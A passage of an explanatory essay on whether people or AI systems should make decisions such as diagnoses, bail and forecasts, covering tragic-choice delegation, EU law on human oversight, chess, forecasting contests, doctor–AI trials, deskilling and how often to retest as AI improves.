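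Reasoning doesn't remove that feeling. Danaher borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If you learn that you married on a Saturday, you stop believing it was a Friday. But if you choose a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York, you may still wish you had seen New York. A moral conflict is like the holiday choice, because the duty you didn't fulfil keeps its force.

People cope with tragic choices between conflicting values by denying the conflict, by passing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Passing it on can just move the distress to others, such as the workers who review violent and abusive posts for social media companies. Danaher assumes that today's machines do not suffer, so giving them the choice spares everyone the distress. The relief depends on people accepting that nobody is to blame for the result. He would hand over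 only tragic choices, only to a reliable system that takes account of the conflicting values, and only if people keep enough decisions to exercise their own moral judgement.

A coin toss would also spare the doctor from having to choose, and Danaher agrees that a lottery is sometimes the right way to decide. But a health service dividing money among many hospitals has to weigh many considerations, which a lottery would ignore and a machine could take into account.

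The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who hand such a choice to a machine remain as responsible as if they had made it themselves. Danaher answers with two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. They are responsible for choosing the arbitrator, but not for where he draws the line. Danaher concedes that companies could use this reasoning as an excuse, as Facebook pointed to the complexity of its algorithm when the algorithm turned out to have helped advertisers target antisemites. He would therefore require open discussion before anyone delegates a choice, and he suggests public insurance funds for people the machine harms.

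The most awkward objection is that machines can make tragic choices harder to ignore. A risk score can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, so its designers have to decide openly which to sacrifice, while a judge can leave the compromise vague. Danaher replies that designers could build a system to hide how it weighs competing values. This conflicts with his own conditions, because if nobody can see how a system weighs the ages of two patients, it is hard to be confident that it does so acceptably, or to explain the result to the family of the patient who died.

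A published rule would give the doctor much of the same relief. If a hospital committee decides in advance how to choose between patients, she doesn't have to make that choice in the middle of the night, and the families can read the reasons. The committee is still responsible, but it has time to think and its members can share the burden. A machine might apply the rule faster, but nothing about the decision would need to be hidden.

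### The price of a human decision

When people decide worse than a machine, keeping them in charge harms those affected by the extra mistakes. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* gives a hypothetical example of an algorithm that is right 75% of the time and a person who is right 65% of the time. Over 1,000 patients, the person makes 100 more mistakes. A wrong diagnosis still leaves a patient ill, even if her doctor took her seriously.

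Keeping decisions from machines can lead to many deaths. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a drug that works so well in a trial that doctors must stop giving patients the placebo. More than 39,000 Americans died in road crashes in a year. If driverless cars could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year's delay would mean about 3,900 more deaths. Nobody knows how far the present safety record would extend to all roads and weather, but that uncertainty is a reason to expand the use of driverless cars gradually, not to keep human drivers everywhere.

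Susienka's argument doesn't conflict with this, because pedestrians have no relationship with a driver that entitles them to a considered human decision. It does conflict in medicine and the courts. A society could accept a few more errors in exchange for hearings in which people feel listened to, but it should know how many, which it can't work out from arguments about dignity.

Leaving the final decision to a person who has the machine's advice often adds fewer errors than the gap in accuracy between the two would suggest. Suppose a doctor is right 65% of the time alone and 72% of the time with advice from an algorithm that is right 75% of the time. Leaving the final decision to her then adds 3 errors per 100 decisions, rather than 10. Experiments generally show this pattern when the machine is more accurate than the person.

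Another compromise is to let a machine approve cases but leave refusals to a person. If software would approve 700 of 1,000 loan applications, staff could concentrate on the other 300 and give reasons to the applicants they refuse, who need them most. Staff could overrule the software only by approving a loan it would have refused, which makes their mistakes easier to count. This suits loans better than bail, because a person wrongly released on bail can harm a stranger.

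The person affected could also choose whether a human or a machine decides, and could waive any right to a human decision. A patient might prefer the machine's more accurate diagnosis, with a doctor to explain it. But she can choose sensibly only if someone tells her how often the doctor and the machine are wrong.

The case for keeping a decision with people is strongest when the machine's advantage is small or unproven, a mistake would be permanent, and the person affected has a good claim to be heard. Sentencing someone to life in prison fits this description well. The case is weakest for decisions such as spam filtering, where mistakes are minor and easily corrected, and for driving in conditions where a long record shows that the machine does less harm than people do.

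### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, so a company can't always avoid the law by having an employee formally approve the result.

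Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

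Neither article requires evidence that the person improves the decisions. Article 14 warns about accepting a machine's mistakes but doesn't mention the opposite error of rejecting its correct answers, which did more damage among the bail judges and hiring managers. A hospital could apparently satisfy Article 14 with a trained doctor who has the time and authority to overrule a diagnostic system, even if most of her overrides were wrong.

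## Does the human advantage last as machines improve?

When a hospital reserves some decisions for doctors, it relies on evidence about a particular machine, and a better machine may arrive before that evidence is a year old. In some fields people have already lost their advantage, and chess has one of the longest records of how that happens.

### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who had won their previous match 15 months earlier. *When Humans Add Negative Value* (Nielsen, 2025) reports that a strong player working with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone for about a decade. Players called these pairs centaurs.

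In 2005 a team called ZackS, with no strong human player, beat a team that had a grandmaster, another highly rated player and a computer. Nielsen writes that ZackS simply played whatever its computer recommended, while Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing several computers at once. If Kasparov was right, people still contributed to the win in 2005, though no longer through chess skill.

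The gap is now very wide. Nielsen puts the best programs at a rating of about 3,550 and the best people at about 2,850. Under the standard rating formula, a player 700 points behind should score

1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)),

or fewer than 2 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. People and programs rarely play each other in rated games, so this is only a rough guide.

Correspondence chess is a better test of whether people still add anything. Players have days to consider each move, and the international federation lets them use computers. Both sides have much the same help from machines, so any difference in results should come mainly from the people. Most games between leading players now end in draws. We would expect draws if people seldom find anything the programs miss, but they could also happen if both players find the same improvements.

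People can go from helping to harming without getting any worse themselves. Suppose a machine's error rate is *e*. A person corrects a share *h* of its mistakes and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its right answers. She improves the results only if *he* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*), which means when

*e* > *f* / (*h* + *f*).

The table shows what happens to someone who corrects half the machine's mistakes and spoils 2% of its right answers.

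| Machine's error rate | Mistakes corrected, in 10,000 cases | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 180 | 320 |
| 5% | 250 | 190 | 60 |
| 2.5% | 125 | 195 | −70 |
| 1% | 50 | 198 | −148 |

Letting her overrule the machine does more harm than good once the machine's error rate falls below about 3.8%. If the rate starts at 10% and halves every year, that takes less than a year and a half. An employer who tested her at the start would have good evidence for letting her overrule the machine, but it would soon be out of date.

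### Forecasting world events

Elections, wars and prices seem harder for machines to forecast, because each event is partly new. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were well ahead of AI until recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an average squared error of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model at the time. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

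AI seems to have caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some questions in ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing contest, come automatically from data such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on or forecast events.

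The superforecasters' advantage was greatest on the market questions. In April they led the nearest AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, though its lead was too small to rule out chance.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are competing against people who last took part in 2024. The institute uses statistics to extend the old human results to new questions and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

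Another contest avoids this problem because people and AI answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
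|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from chance, but four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. People took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. So a company that needed one forecaster could still have done best with a person, if it had known which one to choose.

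The market questions on ForecastBench show less about human or AI insight than the rankings suggest, because forecasters see the market's current price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than if they had copied the price. None reliably beat it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Both may have done well mainly by not changing a forecast that was already good.

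### Do people and machines make different mistakes?

Two equally good forecasters can improve each other's forecasts if they make mistakes on different questions. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI whose accuracy she doesn't know. If she had records showing how her forecasts, the AI's forecasts and the outcomes were related, any new information from the AI would help. Without those records, she needs to know something about her own errors and the AI's.

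A forecaster can provably improve her forecasts by using an AI's if the AI's forecasts are related to the truth by at least some known amount, and its errors are unrelated to hers or tend to go the opposite way. To do this, she finds the part of the AI's forecast that she couldn't have predicted from her own, and moves her forecast a little in that direction.

Shared errors make a guarantee harder. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and γ the highest plausible covariance between its errors and hers. Let *R*² be the share of the variation in outcomes that her own forecasts explain. In their basic model, Byun and Wilder's condition for a guaranteed gain amounts to

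γ < δ(1 − *R*²).

The same mathematics applies when a person's forecast is meant to improve a machine's. If the machine explains half the variation in outcomes, γ must be below 0.5δ for the person to be sure of helping. If it explains 90%, γ must be below 0.1δ. So as the machine improves, the person must share less of the machine's error.

Byun and Wilder then measured how much human and AI errors overlap, using GPT-5 and people's forecasts from two sources. On ForecastBench questions, the correlation between the errors was 0.96, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22. Telling the AI to reason against the usual view lowered these figures to 0.50 and −0.34. This was the only one of 12 attempts with different prompts that made the correlation negative, and it cut the error of the person's best forecast by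 about 6%.

Some overlap in errors is unavoidable. If a person and an AI both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, they will be wrong by the same amount whichever side comes up. The human forecasts in the ForecastBench data had an average squared error of 0.514, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. The figure of 0.96 is therefore a doubtful guide to how much skilled forecasters have in common with AI. The lower figure for the experiments suggests that the overlap varies considerably between fields.

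### Doctors with AI and AI alone

The 2026 emergency room study compared an AI with doctors working alone. Other trials also gave some doctors an AI, which shows whether they could improve on its performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 74% for doctors with conventional resources, 76% for doctors who also had GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

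Doctors have since become better at using AI, or the AI has become easier to use well. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly unaided and 82.6% with a language model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it.

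*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. But the trial did not show that doctors with AI did better than AI alone, which is a higher standard than doing better than unaided doctors. An earlier trial of treatment decisions had a similar result.

The study of 46 physicians helps explain why. When doctors were wrong and the language model was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it gave no supporting citation and 77% of the time if it gave one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one. Citations made doctors more willing to follow the model whether or not it was right.

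Suppose these rates stay the same while the AI improves. The table shows how many final answers would be right in 100 disagreements where either the doctor or the AI is right.

| AI right in | Doctor decides, no citations | Doctor decides, with citations | Always follow the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disagreements | 63 | 56 | 50 |
| 80 disagreements | 46 | 69 | 80 |

With the weaker AI, the doctor's judgement improves decisions, and citations reduce that benefit. With the stronger AI, citations help, but following the AI every time would be better. This changes when the AI is right in about 60% of its disagreements with the doctor. Doctors may adapt as they learn how good a system is, but they would have to do so about as fast as the systems improve.

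### Machines catch up and people lose practice

Machines close the gap partly by getting the information and handling the kinds of case that used to give people an advantage. Language models now read notes that only doctors used to read, and Waymo's cars receive information about power cuts. Margondai and colleagues find that AI has repeatedly gone from performing well below experts to matching or beating them in one to two years. In late 2023, for example, the best model scored 39% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while specialists scored 65%. Models passed the specialists within about a year.

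People may also get worse at making decisions if they seldom make them without help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. Margondai and colleagues report that the share of these procedures in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

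A fall of that size would matter, but its cause is uncertain. The study was not randomised, it covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas. For example, if doctors find adenomas in 35% of high-risk patients and 15% of the rest, a drop in the share of high-risk patients from 67% to 37% would lower the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% with no loss of skill. That would be a large shift, so differences in risk may explain only part of the fall.

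Critics also noted that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. An earlier randomised trial found that the same class of AI did not improve detection, so it is less clear why doctors would have come to depend on it.

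Aviation provides better evidence. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skill but become worse at following what is happening, diagnosing faults and deciding what to do next. A person needs those skills to take over from a machine in an unusual case. However, two reviews covering more than 100 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. AI may affect skills differently because it can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but researchers have yet to establish this.

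Automation can still be worthwhile when people lose skill by relying on it. Suppose an AI raises the detection of adenomas by 1 percentage point when it is working, and doctors detect 6 points fewer when it isn't. Patients as a whole are better off unless the AI is out of action in more than one procedure in seven. But doctors who are out of practice may also miss more of the AI's mistakes while it is working, which this calculation leaves out. In the earlier example, a person who corrected half of the machine's mistakes would start doing harm once its error rate fell below 3.8%. If they corrected only a quarter, that threshold would rise to 7.4%.

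A hospital can slow the loss of skill by having doctors handle some cases unaided, or give their own answer before they see the AI's. This harms patients if the doctors do worse without the AI. A hospital can avoid that harm by using old cases for practice, or by having the AI check each answer before anyone acts on it.

### Why some advantages may last

New situations keep arising, and some people create them on purpose. After developers repaired the weakness in Go programs, new attackers found variations that still worked. Fraudsters also have reason to look for what a bank's latest software misses. Each repair removes some exceptions, but people will still meet cases that machines haven't yet been trained on.

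Some facts will also remain unrecorded however well machines reason, because someone has to be there to notice the bracelet, open the cupboard or press on the patient's stomach. Robots are still poor at this kind of work. The 2026 AI Index from Stanford University, which Margondai and colleagues cite, reports that they have a 12% success rate on real household tasks. People may therefore keep their advantage in gathering facts for longer than their advantage in judgement, but they may end up gathering those facts for a machine that makes the decision.

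People's mistakes may also stay different from a machine's even when people make many more of them, so a person could still catch some of the machine's errors. But as the machine improves, those errors make up a smaller share of the cases where the two disagree, and the person needs an increasingly reliable cue to recognize when the machine is wrong.

Progress may be slower on work that computers can't score. Developers train models partly by rewarding right answers, which is easier in mathematics and coding than in choosing a research question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested models on both kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These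 results apply to the models of November 2026, and later models could still learn skills that are harder to train.

### How often to check again

METR's main measure, the time horizon, gives some idea of how quickly a division of work between people and machines can go out of date. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model is likely to complete half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, and the update found some abilities still improving exponentially. METR's other estimates of the doubling time (2026) range from 89 days,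 for models since 2024, to about seven months, for 2019 to 2025.

If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months.

| Time since the last check | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

An organisation that reviews its rules once a year could therefore be relying on tests of models that managed tasks only an eighth as long as current models can. For work that general-purpose AI can do on a computer, it makes sense to repeat the tests every three or four months and whenever a new model comes into use. A points table for bail doesn't improve between versions, so the reasons to repeat the tests are changes in the defendants or the judges.

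The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Neither figure measures how well a model will do in a particular office. METR warns that its tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear measures of success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the length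 of task AI can handle in real work also doubled every four months, it would be about 20 months behind. Naam argues that it is growing more slowly than that, at least at OpenAI between June and October. METR's trend is therefore a reason to test often, but the organisation has to use its own cases to decide who should do the work.

A fair test of whether a new machine has improved on the old one runs both afresh on a sample that includes cases the old machine got right. Testing the new machine only on cases in which people rightly overruled the old one makes it look better than it is. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of getting each of 1,000 cases right, and its mistakes are random. It will get about 100 wrong, but if it tries those 100 again, it will get about 90 right without having improved.

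People also need to be retested, on cases they haven't seen and without the machine's help. Otherwise a hospital may keep reserving a decision for its doctors because of a skill they had three years ago.
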